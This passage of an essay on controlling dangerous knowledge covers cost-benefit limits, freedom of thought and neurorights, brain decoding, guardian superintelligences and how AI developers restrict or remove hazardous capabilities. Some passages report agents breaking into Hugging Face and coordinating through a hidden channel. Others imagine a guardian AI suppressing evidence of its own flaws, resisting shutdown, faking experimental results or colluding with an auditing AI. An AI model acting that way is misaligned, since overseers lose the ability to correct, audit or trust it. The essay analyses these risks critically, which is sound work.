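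The benefit is even harder to estimate. It is the yearly risk without the restriction multiplied by the share of that risk the restriction removes, and nobody knows either number. If the risk is one in 1,000 a year, a restriction that needs a one-in-10,000 reduction to justify its cost has to prevent a tenth of the risk. If the risk is one in 100,000, even a perfect restriction would not be worth $10 billion a year.

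Some people would set L far higher, because human extinction would also prevent all future lives. With a large enough L, almost any restriction that reduces the risk passes the test, but avoiding restrictions that increase the risk becomes just as important. Morse reports that Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that pathogen rules might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. If the lost research would have lowered the yearly risk by 0.5 in 10,000, the restriction in the main example would have to prevent a yearly risk of 1.5 in 10,000 to break even.

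The calculation is most useful for comparing broad measures with narrow ones. Bostrom's freedom tags for everyone would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. To justify that with L at $100 trillion, they would have to cut the yearly risk by about 1.2 percentage points, before counting any research lost to fear. Few people think the risk from dangerous knowledge is that high in a single year. The 23 interviewers needed for the technical staff of leading AI companies would cost about $4.6 million a year at $200,000 each, and would need to cut the yearly risk by only about one in 22 million. But if fear of the interviews reduced those employees' research, worth $10 billion a year, by 1 percent, the cost would rise by $100 million, more than 20 times the interviewers' salaries.

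## Freedom of thought and neurorights

Under human rights law, a few rights may not be violated even in an emergency, including freedom from torture and freedom of thought. If a form of monitoring violates freedom of thought, a government may not use it, however many lives it expects to save. Break-even calculations don't apply to such monitoring, because they assume that a large enough benefit could outweigh any harm a restriction does.

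### One absolute right among several limited ones

Lawyers call the inner sphere of thought and belief the forum internum. Governments have more room to interfere with what people do outside it, such as speaking, publishing and running experiments. Two 1966 UN treaties set the main rules. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers thought, expression and privacy, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers scientific research.

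| Right | May a state limit it? | May a state suspend it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Thought (Article 18, civil and political) | No | No |
| Practising a religion or belief (Article 18) | Yes, by law, if necessary for public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights | No |
| Expression (Article 19) | Yes, by law, if necessary for other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals | Yes, as far as the emergency strictly requires |
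| Privacy (Article 17) | Yes, if the interference is neither arbitrary nor unlawful | Yes, as far as the emergency strictly requires |
| Scientific research (Article 15, economic and social) | Yes, by law, for the general welfare in a democratic society | The treaty has no emergency clause |

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) interprets Article 18 as allowing no limitations "whatsoever" on freedom of thought. The International Commission of Jurists' *The right to freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief* (2019) adds that this holds even in a public emergency. National security is a ground for limiting expression but not religious practice, as CO Guide's *General Comment 22 on Article 18 of the ICCPR* (1993) points out, so religious meetings formally have slightly more protection from security agencies than scientific ones.

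Research has weaker protection than thought, but governments still need good reasons to restrict it. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says in its *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) that scientists may set their own aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad and, in principle, publish their results. Any limit must be set by law, serve the general welfare and respect the core of the right. It must also be the least restrictive measure that would work, and its burdens must not outweigh its benefits. These last two conditions closely match the fourth and fifth premises of the case for monitoring.

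The committee requires especially strict justification for limits on the content of research. It accepts the precautionary principle, under which states act against serious and irreversible harm before scientists are certain of it, but applies the principle more readily to the use of discoveries than to research itself. In controversial cases, it wants governments to make the risks public so that society can decide whether to accept them. This works badly for information hazards, because public debate about the risk could spread the dangerous idea.

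These comments do not bind states. In *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann examine whether the comment on science has enough legitimacy to influence states anyway. Of the two covenants, the United States has ratified only the one on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. The two countries that matter most to the draft AI agreement therefore share no binding commitment under these treaties to freedom of thought or freedom of research.

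### What the right protects

International law does not define thought. In *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first comprehensive attempt within the UN system to explain what the right to freedom of thought covers. He noted that the right's drafters in the 1940s had scientists in mind as well as religious dissenters.

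According to Shaheed, the right to freedom of thought protects people from having to reveal their thoughts. It also forbids punishing people for their thoughts, including fantasies and intentions they have not acted on, even if the authorities guessed those thoughts wrongly. Finally, it forbids some ways of changing thoughts, such as threats, drugs given without consent, and manipulation. It allows ordinary persuasion, and the boundary between persuasion and manipulation may depend on whether the influence was hidden and how much power the influencer had.

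Shaheed also discusses the more disputed idea that states have a duty to create good conditions for thinking, for instance by giving people access to information. If states have this duty, censoring dangerous knowledge could interfere with freedom of thought as well as freedom of expression. Some of the people he consulted feared that governments would use the duty to justify propaganda.

One scholar told Shaheed that freedom of thought was "the only human right without any real application". The Human Rights Committee has hardly ever applied it. Shaheed found one possible exception, the case of Kang Yong-joo, whom South Korea kept in solitary confinement for 13 years because he would not renounce the communist views officials attributed to him. In two other cases, the committee found a violation of free expression and saw no need to consider freedom of thought.

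This lack of cases leaves basic matters unclear. Read literally, a ban on forced disclosure would stop courts from asking witnesses what they knew or intended, which courts do routinely. The ban must be narrower than that, but it could still affect the interviews in the draft AI agreement. An inspector who asks which experiments a researcher ran last month is asking about conduct, but if the inspector asks whether the researcher has thought of a way to train models with fewer chips, penalizing silence would come close to what the right forbids, because the question asks for a thought. A compulsory lie detector test would come even closer, because it is meant to reveal what someone has decided not to say.

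### A diary, a notebook, a conversation, a chatbot and a brain scan

The right to freedom of thought would protect very little against today's surveillance if it covered only thoughts that people never express or record, but extending it to everything that helps people think would prevent police from ever searching a computer.

Some of the experts Shaheed consulted consider diaries, notebooks and search histories a form of thought. People with dementia, for example, may use a phone as a substitute for memory. German law recognizes a core of private life that the state may never enter. In 1989 Germany's constitutional court considered whether prosecutors could use a murder defendant's private notes about his violent urges. The eight judges split evenly, so the conviction stood. The four who would allow the notes reasoned that the man had let his thoughts out of the inner sphere he controlled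 by writing them down.

**A private notebook of equations** is less intimate than a diary but may be more important to thinking. When a historian described Richard Feynman's notes as a record of his work, Feynman objected that he had done the work on the paper. Few people can do a long derivation in their heads, so an official who could read such a notebook at any time could in effect watch a physicist think. But absolute protection would stop police from reading a bomber's plans. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to record information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Academic research can count as a reasonable excuse. Shaheed worries that such laws punish thought rather than conduct. A reasonable compromise is to let police read a suspect's notebook with a warrant, but to treat a general duty to submit private notes for inspection as forced disclosure.

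A conversation between two colleagues is expression, even if neither has finished the thought. Canada's Supreme Court has observed that many thoughts become complete only when people express them, but Shaheed warns that protecting every expression of thought absolutely would stretch the right too far. A government may therefore restrict what the colleagues tell each other if it meets the conditions of Article 19, though in the United States ordering them to keep quiet could be an unlawful prior restraint. By contrast, Germany's highest criminal court refused in 2011 to admit a secret recording of a murder suspect talking to himself in his car, because he had only been thinking aloud.

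**A dialogue with an AI system** resembles both a notebook and a conversation. The user may be thinking aloud, but the system answers, a company usually keeps the record, and the dangerous part of the idea may come from the model. A model on the user's own computer is closer to a notebook. Making a model refuse certain questions interferes less with thought than reporting the person who asked, because a refusal withholds information but does not reveal or punish what the user was thinking.

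A brain recording has the strongest claim to absolute protection if it reveals something the person never chose to express. If police decoded a patient's unspoken words from a recording made for medical treatment, they would be forcing a disclosure, because the patient agreed to the recording only for treatment. Many recordings reveal much less, such as that a driver is falling asleep. The legal scholar Nita Farahany distinguishes thoughts with substantive content from emotions and preferences. On her view, an absolute right might not cover a fatigue sensor, and the driver would have to rely on privacy law. Others consider emotions an integral part of thinking.

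### What brain decoding can do

The most impressive decoders are surgical implants for people who cannot speak. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with a paralysing disease could talk through a computer that got about 97 percent of his words right. The implant read the signals his brain produced when he tried to speak. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Their system could also pick up some words that volunteers had not been asked to imagine saying, such as numbers while they counted shapes on a screen. To prevent this, the team tested a password that the user had to think before decoding began.

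Decoding without surgery is much less precise. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues had three volunteers listen to stories in an MRI scanner for 16 hours each, and used the scans to train a computer model to predict each person's brain responses. For a new story, a language model generated possible wordings, and the system kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan. The system recovered the gist of stories the volunteers heard, and of some they only imagined, but rarely the exact words. It barely beat chance on people whose scans had not been used in training, and volunteers could block it by silently naming animals. In 2025 Tang and Huth reduced the training for a new person to about an hour.

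Wearable devices mostly measure mental states rather than the content of thoughts. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes headbands that check whether miners and truck drivers are alert. A Chinese power company has reportedly sent workers home because of warnings from sensors in their hats.

Some claims in this field have not held up. Shaheed's report mentions a study that identified suicidal thoughts from brain scans with up to 91 percent accuracy. The researchers, who had scanned only 34 young people, retracted it in 2023 after critics found a flaw in the analysis. Even if the 91 percent figure had been right, it would be far too low for screening, because most alarms are false when few of the people screened have what the test is looking for.

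A government could not use any of this technology to search for dangerous ideas. Training the 2023 decoder takes 16 hours per person, so training it on the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the leading AI companies would keep 40 scanners busy for a year of 2,000 working hours. A scanner would also have to be running when the idea came, and Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out for a walk. The decoders are best at language, but a new idea in physics may first come as an image or a hunch. A researcher who wanted to hide something could also block the decoding by thinking about animals.

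### From two papers to the Chilean constitution

The movement for neurorights, which would protect the brain, brain data and mental privacy, began before most of these results. In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four rights. Cognitive liberty would let people decide whether to use neurotechnology. Mental privacy would protect brain data, mental integrity would protect people from harmful interference with their brains, and psychological continuity would protect their sense of who they are. Later that year the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste and more than 20 colleagues published a similar appeal in *Nature*. They wanted companies to keep brain data private unless the person explicitly agreed to share it, and they wanted governments to strictly regulate its sale.

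Chile was the first country to put such protection in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and information drawn from it. Senator Guido Girardi, who had championed the amendment, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records electrical activity in the brain. Because he used the free version of the software, he could not export his own recordings, while Emotiv kept them on its servers and could use anonymized data for research. Girardi sued. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms, but in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The judges treated research on brain data as requiring specific consent, which accepting a product's general terms does not provide.

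The ruling is important for consumers, but it has little bearing on monitoring by the state, because nobody had decoded Girardi's thoughts or tried to force him to wear the headset.

American states have also focused on companies. By August 2026, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont protected brain data to some extent, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Their laws differ greatly. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* explains that Colorado's 2024 act adds neural data to the state's privacy law as a kind of biological data, which the law covers only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. The law might therefore not cover an employer that already knows whose brain it is measuring. In Illinois, a bill to require written notice and consent had not passed when Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy* appeared.

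California went further in September 2026 with a law on workplace surveillance that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer employees' emotions (Hunton, *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company could easily afford unless officials counted many violations. The law exempts tools that ensure safety, and defence and national security work where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary. A laboratory that monitored its scientists' brains to prevent a catastrophic discovery would try to use both exemptions. In the same month, the governor vetoed a broad ban on selling sensitive personal data as "a step too far" (Grande, *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*, 2026).

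### UNESCO's recommendation

The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance for national policies. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* explains that the standard links freedom of thought to consent, so people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology.

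According to a brochure from three of UNESCO's national commissions, the recommendation requires that brain monitoring at work be strictly voluntary and that workers be able to withdraw, so a laboratory could not make it a condition of handling dangerous pathogens. The recommendation also covers data from eye movements, heart rate and skin, if somebody could use them to infer a mental state. This is broader than the definition in California's new law, which excludes neural information inferred from other sources.

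On surveillance, however, UNESCO's wording is weaker than the UN covenant's. UNESCO tells states to prevent "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". A government could argue that surveillance is neither arbitrary nor unlawful if parliament has approved it to prevent mass murder. Privacy law allows this argument, but Article 18 of the covenant does not if the surveillance reveals thoughts.

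At the end of 2026, legal protection of brain data from companies is patchy, and nobody can enforce the global standard. The right to freedom of thought in the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is still the rule that would most clearly stop a government from reading minds.

### Do people need new rights?

Critics of neurorights think that existing rights are enough. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that the proposed rights are poorly defined and neglect existing human rights law. He would rather develop that law, including freedom of thought. People already have rights to privacy, to bodily integrity and not to incriminate themselves. In 2010, for example, India's Supreme Court relied on the rights to liberty and against self-incrimination when it banned compulsory brain tests of suspects. Two years earlier, an Indian court had given a woman a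 life sentence for murder after accepting a brain test as evidence that she remembered the crime.

Critics also object to treating the brain as a special case. A search history or a year of chats with an AI system reveals far more about most people's ideas than a brain-sensing headband can. A law that protects only signals from the nervous system would leave those records unprotected and might give people a false sense of security.

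Supporters can answer that general rights are slow to enforce. Girardi had to take his case to the Supreme Court to get his data deleted, whereas a clear rule could set out a company's duties before it sells anything. This is a good argument for detailed rules on brain data, but they don't need the status of new human rights. New rights could even do harm if governments treated them as replacements for freedom of thought, because the newer texts contain exceptions. Ienca and Andorno pointed out that most human rights have limits and discussed limits on the rights they proposed.

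### A thought that would kill millions

One argument for keeping freedom of thought absolute is that people do not fully control their thoughts, since nobody can decide against having an idea before having it. Another is that a thought hurts nobody until the thinker does something, so the state can wait and act against the conduct.

Another argument for an absolute rule is that a government able to read minds could find its opponents before they spoke to each other, and the people best placed to expose abuse would be the easiest to stop. Exceptions also tend to grow. Shaheed describes how terrorism laws have moved from punishing attacks towards punishing people for what they read. An absolute rule also protects against officials who sincerely believe that their emergency justifies an exception.

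Suppose "easy nukes" are real, and anyone who knows the right arrangement can make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A man who wants to kill as many people as possible is alone with these materials and works out the arrangement in his head. He has told nobody and written nothing down, so only a device that reads his thoughts could reveal this in time to save a city. Refusing to use it would protect his mental privacy, but millions of people would die and so lose their own freedom of thought. Some philosophers, such as Michael Moore, hold that moral prohibitions are binding in nearly all cases but give way when keeping them would be catastrophic. It is hard to consider this case and still insist that the number of deaths could never matter.

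Courts have sometimes refused to let the number of lives saved justify killing. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard to save more people on the ground. Although the court was committed to absolute rules, it left open what would follow if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself.

The example is less useful as an argument for monitoring, because it assumes we know who the man is and what he is about to think. A real government would know neither, so it would have to read everyone's thoughts all the time to catch his. That means weighing a possible catastrophe against the loss of mental privacy for 8.2 billion people, some of whom the system would wrongly accuse.

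Timing is a second problem. If the man needs only a minute to build the device, the police will arrive too late even if they learn of the idea at once. If he needs a week, he has to handle the parts and perhaps test them, and cameras or neighbours might notice. Reading his mind makes the difference only if the police have time to reach him before the attack, but his preparations are too quick or too ordinary for anyone to notice. A thought reader linked to an automatic restraint could stop him within the minute, but it would also restrain people by mistake.

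The system would also create an information hazard, because its records would preserve ideas that might otherwise have died with their inventors.

The example shows that an absolute moral rule may fail in extreme cases, but it does not identify a policy that would be justified in them. There is good reason to keep the legal rule absolute, because any government that feared a catastrophe could invoke an exception, and the technology to use that exception well does not exist. The legal rule prohibits compulsory brain monitoring, punishment for ideas, and threats that force researchers to disclose unexpressed thoughts. It allows laboratory inspections and publication reviews that meet the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality.

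## A guardian superintelligence that alone holds dangerous knowledge

In inspections, publication reviews and message searches, a person reads private material and may learn something dangerous. A guardian superintelligence could replace that person, monitoring research itself and keeping any dangerous knowledge it found secret from everyone. Nobody can build such a system yet, but two early proposals describe what it might do.

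### The sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a superintelligence that serves as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He called it a sysop, short for system operator, and described it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever people asked, except for requests that broke rules protecting everyone, such as a request to kill somebody.

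His reasoning resembles the vulnerable world hypothesis. He thought that if every new superintelligence ran its own territory, most might be good, but one would eventually attack the rest, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will find the ace of spades. He also worried that the rulers of a perfectly defended territory could torture the people inside and no outsider could stop them.

The sysop would leave researchers almost entirely free. In Yudkowsky's example, a man can do anything with the matter he owns, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error. In 2001, someone on a mailing list asked whether the sysop would let him simulate intelligent beings who would suffer and then die. The answer, in the thread *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, was that the sysop would not let him make the simulation detailed enough to create real persons, so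 he would have to study the question more abstractly.

The sysop therefore blocks harmful acts and has little reason to block ideas. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, people could presumably still publish the design, because the sysop would stop anyone who tried to assemble one. Secrecy matters only if the guardian is weaker and can read what people write but cannot control every object they touch.

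In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, a message from December 2001, Yudkowsky called the sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", since in his view the first friendly superintelligence, not its programmers, would decide whether the world needed one. He now wants governments to stop all development of superintelligence. The blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) criticises both positions as forms of absolute control.

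### The AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited guardian. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, both online and in the physical world, and would control a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

- preventing technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
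- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- leaving its own goals unchanged and not rapidly altering its own intelligence
- considering suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals
- handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

The first goal gives the nanny broad power to stop any research that might lead to a rival AI or a devastating weapon. Goertzel wants to use the 200 years to learn how to build a superintelligence that turns out well. He accepts that the idea is "odious" but thinks it may be necessary, because people can do more and more damage with less money and intelligence. Hanson could not find this trend in the data. Goertzel's 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent superintelligence for ever.

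According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel thinks a nanny would be much easier, because it would not keep rewriting itself. If he is wrong, building one could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

### Three steps to a guardian

The argument for letting a guardian hold dangerous knowledge has three steps:

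1. It could recognize hazards that people miss.
2. It could read everything without any human reading it.
3. It could withhold only the dangerous part of a discovery and release the rest.

If all three are true, a guardian would support the second and third premises (recognition and containment) of the case for monitoring, with less loss of privacy. It would not support the first premise, and a guardian of ideas is unnecessary if attackers still lack the skill or the uranium.

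The first step is plausible. Goertzel compares the nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. A system that had read all of immunology might have predicted the mousepox result before the experiment. But intelligence cannot always replace evidence. The transformer's growing advantage became clear only when people trained larger models, so a guardian might have had to run those experiments itself in 2017, in which case it would have discovered dangerous things before any human did.

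The guardian would also have to stay ahead of people. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, pointed out that a sysop must be able to out-think any alliance of the people it supervises, so it would have to keep improving as they did. Goertzel's nanny is not allowed to improve quickly, so it would have to hold everyone else back.

The second step improves privacy, because a guardian that acts on its own alarms needs no human to read the flagged messages. False alarms might also do less harm. Sending the police to 1,000 innocent people for every real suspect is intolerable, but refusing each of them one laboratory procedure is much milder. The chilling effect would probably remain, though, because people would still know that something was reading their notes.

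Like vetted access, the third step works for data hazards but not for an idea that fits into one sentence. Anything the guardian removed would also leave a gap that could be a clue, as the missing physics papers were for Flerov.

### Watching for every rediscovery

Hiding a discovery once is not enough, because other people will make it independently. If somebody rediscovered a dangerous idea every four years, the nanny would have to intercept 50 discoveries over its 200-year term. If it had a 99 percent chance of catching each one, its chance of catching them all would be about 61 percent (0.99^50).

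Each discoverer would also still know the idea. The guardian could stop them from publishing it, but would have to watch them for the rest of their lives or alter their memories.

The guardian's task would be more manageable if its mandate were limited to a few named hazards and lasted only until people had built defences against them. But this would not help with discoveries that have no defence, which are the main reason to want a guardian.

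### A censor nobody can check

When a government bans an article, a judge can read it and decide whether the ban is justified, as Warren did with Morland's. A guardian cannot explain its decisions to the public if the explanation would reveal the hazard. Outsiders then cannot tell whether it withheld a result because the result was dangerous, because it made a mistake, or because somebody was using it to hide something embarrassing.

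Goertzel's design makes this problem worse. The nanny must prevent technologies that threaten its work, and a method for switching it off would be one. It might therefore classify evidence of a fatal flaw in its own design as dangerous knowledge and suppress it, even though people would need to know about it. Goertzel considers what would happen if somebody noticed such a flaw soon after the nanny started work, but his only answer is "Oops."

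The rule about majorities does not solve this, because people cannot vote on information they do not have. The nanny would have to predict how they would vote, and so would be judging its own case.

Something similar happened on a small scale in 2010 at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. A user posted a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years, which made the idea famous. To argue that the ban was unjustified, members had to discuss the banned idea and explain why it was harmless.

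Audits could help. For example, a small panel sworn to secrecy could read a random sample of what the guardian withheld. If 5 percent of the guardian's decisions to withhold were abusive, a sample of 50 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one abusive decision (1 − 0.95^50). But the panel would also learn dozens of dangerous secrets. And the better the guardian is at recognizing hazards that people miss, the harder it may be for the panel to tell a good decision from a bad one.

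A second AI system could do the audit and report only whether it agreed. It might not need to be as intelligent as the guardian, since checking an argument is often easier than finding one. The proof assistant Lean, for example, can check proofs it could not have invented, but no program can prove that an idea would let somebody kill millions. The two AI systems might also share blind spots or work together against their overseers. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Astra avec de nouveaux garde-fous contre les usages malveillants* recounts that in July 2026 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's servers and coordinated through a hidden channel without human instructions. Systems from rival developers would be less likely to fail in the same way, but people would still have to trust at least one of them.

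### Steering scientists in secret

If a guardian openly refuses to let someone investigate a subject, they learn from the refusal where to look. The guardian could avoid this by secretly steering them away. For example, an AI assistant could leave a promising method off its list of suggestions, or a laboratory instrument could display a false result. Such manipulation violates the right to freedom of thought.

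Secret steering would also damage research on harmless subjects. If scientists learned that the guardian had faked some experimental failures, they would have reason to doubt every failed experiment. Repeating an experiment would not remove the doubt, because the guardian could interfere again. Engineers and doctors might also unknowingly rely on false measurements.

The guardian's designers could instead let it refuse requests but forbid it to lie. Voters could approve this policy for broad fields, such as virology, without learning any secrets. To make refusals less informative, the guardian could refuse some harmless requests at random. If nine out of ten refusals were decoys, each refusal would reveal much less, but the guardian would block nine harmless projects for every dangerous one.

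### One store of secrets

A guardian would hold the world's most complete collection of dangerous knowledge. It could not just delete what it found, because it would need a description of each hazard to recognize when someone else discovered it. Anyone who stole the collection or gained control of the guardian would have all of it at once.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that relying on a single superintelligence is unsafe. He treated this as a factual claim for the superintelligence to assess, and thought that a friendly one would not become a sysop if the claim were true. He also argued that power corrupts people because of how they evolved, and need not corrupt other minds. Even if he is right about that, a human could secretly build in a way to take control of the superintelligence.

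Goertzel replies that developers would have good reason not to do this, because others might torture them for the password. He adds that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. The second answer is more reassuring, although more people would also learn about the guardian's weaknesses if the project were open.

A sunset clause, which ends the guardian's authority on a fixed date, would limit the total risk of theft or serious misuse. If that risk is 1 percent a year, it adds up to 87 percent over 200 years but only 18 percent over 20. However, someone must take over the secrets when the term ends. Goertzel's nanny would hand control to an even more intelligent AI, and he suggests restarting the nanny for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remain unsolved. Fehlinger wondered whether programmers would tell a sysop when to stop. Yudkowsky replied that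 they would not program this, because a sysop is a friendly superintelligence that has itself decided the role is needed.

### How AI companies restrict access

AI developers already decide who may use some hazardous capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* explains that such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The first users were vetted organizations in a programme called Daybreak. According to Clubic, OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to another group of professionals.

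In November OpenAI announced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set, and directs security teams to apply through Daybreak. The model is a version of Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope* (Riley, 2026). Anthropic likewise releases one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

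These companies have far less power than either imagined guardian:

| | Sysop | AI nanny | AI developer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can watch | All matter in the solar system | Online and physical activity worldwide | How customers use its models |
| What it can stop | Any act that breaks the rules | Any technology that threatens its goals | Requests to its models |
| Who can overrule it | Nobody | Nobody, though people may suggest that it is mistaken | Managers, courts and lawmakers |
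| When its power ends | When it decides that nobody needs a sysop | Within 200 years | When the company or the law changes the policy |

People can also object to a company's decisions. Paying customers complained when they had to wait for Astra, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within hours. But the company still sets the threshold, runs the tests, chooses whom to trust and sells the product. A customer who thinks a refusal is mistaken is unlikely to see the reasons for it.

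Restricting one model does not stop others from gaining the same abilities. Clubic notes that in May 2026, months before Astra's release, Google's security researchers reported the first attack devised entirely by an AI to exploit an unknown software flaw. Astra's restrictions are also imperfect. By OpenAI's figures, it refuses 91.5 percent of requests for malicious help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore also monitors suspicious accounts across several conversations.

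Keeping a capability inside the company does not make it safe either. OpenAI took about a week to detect that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a guardian that held every dangerous secret could do far more harm in that time.

### Removing knowledge from models

Developers can also try to build models that do not have the dangerous knowledge in the first place. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot refuse requests after the release. Researchers have tested three main methods:

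- **Unlearning** trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has.
- **Filtering** removes texts on a dangerous subject before the model learns from them.
- **Suppression during training** filters the texts and also repeatedly adjusts the model so that it gets worse at predicting texts on that subject.

Researchers usually test the removal of knowledge by measuring how much fine-tuning, or further training on a particular subject, is needed to restore it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed biology texts that could help with weapons from a language model's training data. The model's general abilities did not suffer, and it resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words and fragments of words).

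Suppression may last even longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It reports that fine-tuning can quickly undo unlearning, while filtering holds up better. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model with suppression needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a filtered one. But leading models are far bigger, and a determined attacker with enough text and chips can still do the training.

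Filtering is also common in AI models that work with biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. It adds that nobody had yet tested how well this protection resists tampering in biological models, or whether it gets stronger as they grow. Among language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger ones, which is encouraging.

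Removing dangerous knowledge from models avoids the problem of keeping it in one place, since no system has to hold it. But developers can remove only what they already recognize as dangerous. A capable model might also work out a missing fact from the science that remains, or read it in a document that a user supplies. Removal can also take out medical knowledge that doctors need. One newer technique produces two versions of a model, one with the hazardous capability and one without, so that a developer can give the hazardous version only to trusted users. The developer then has to guard that version and decide whom to trust.
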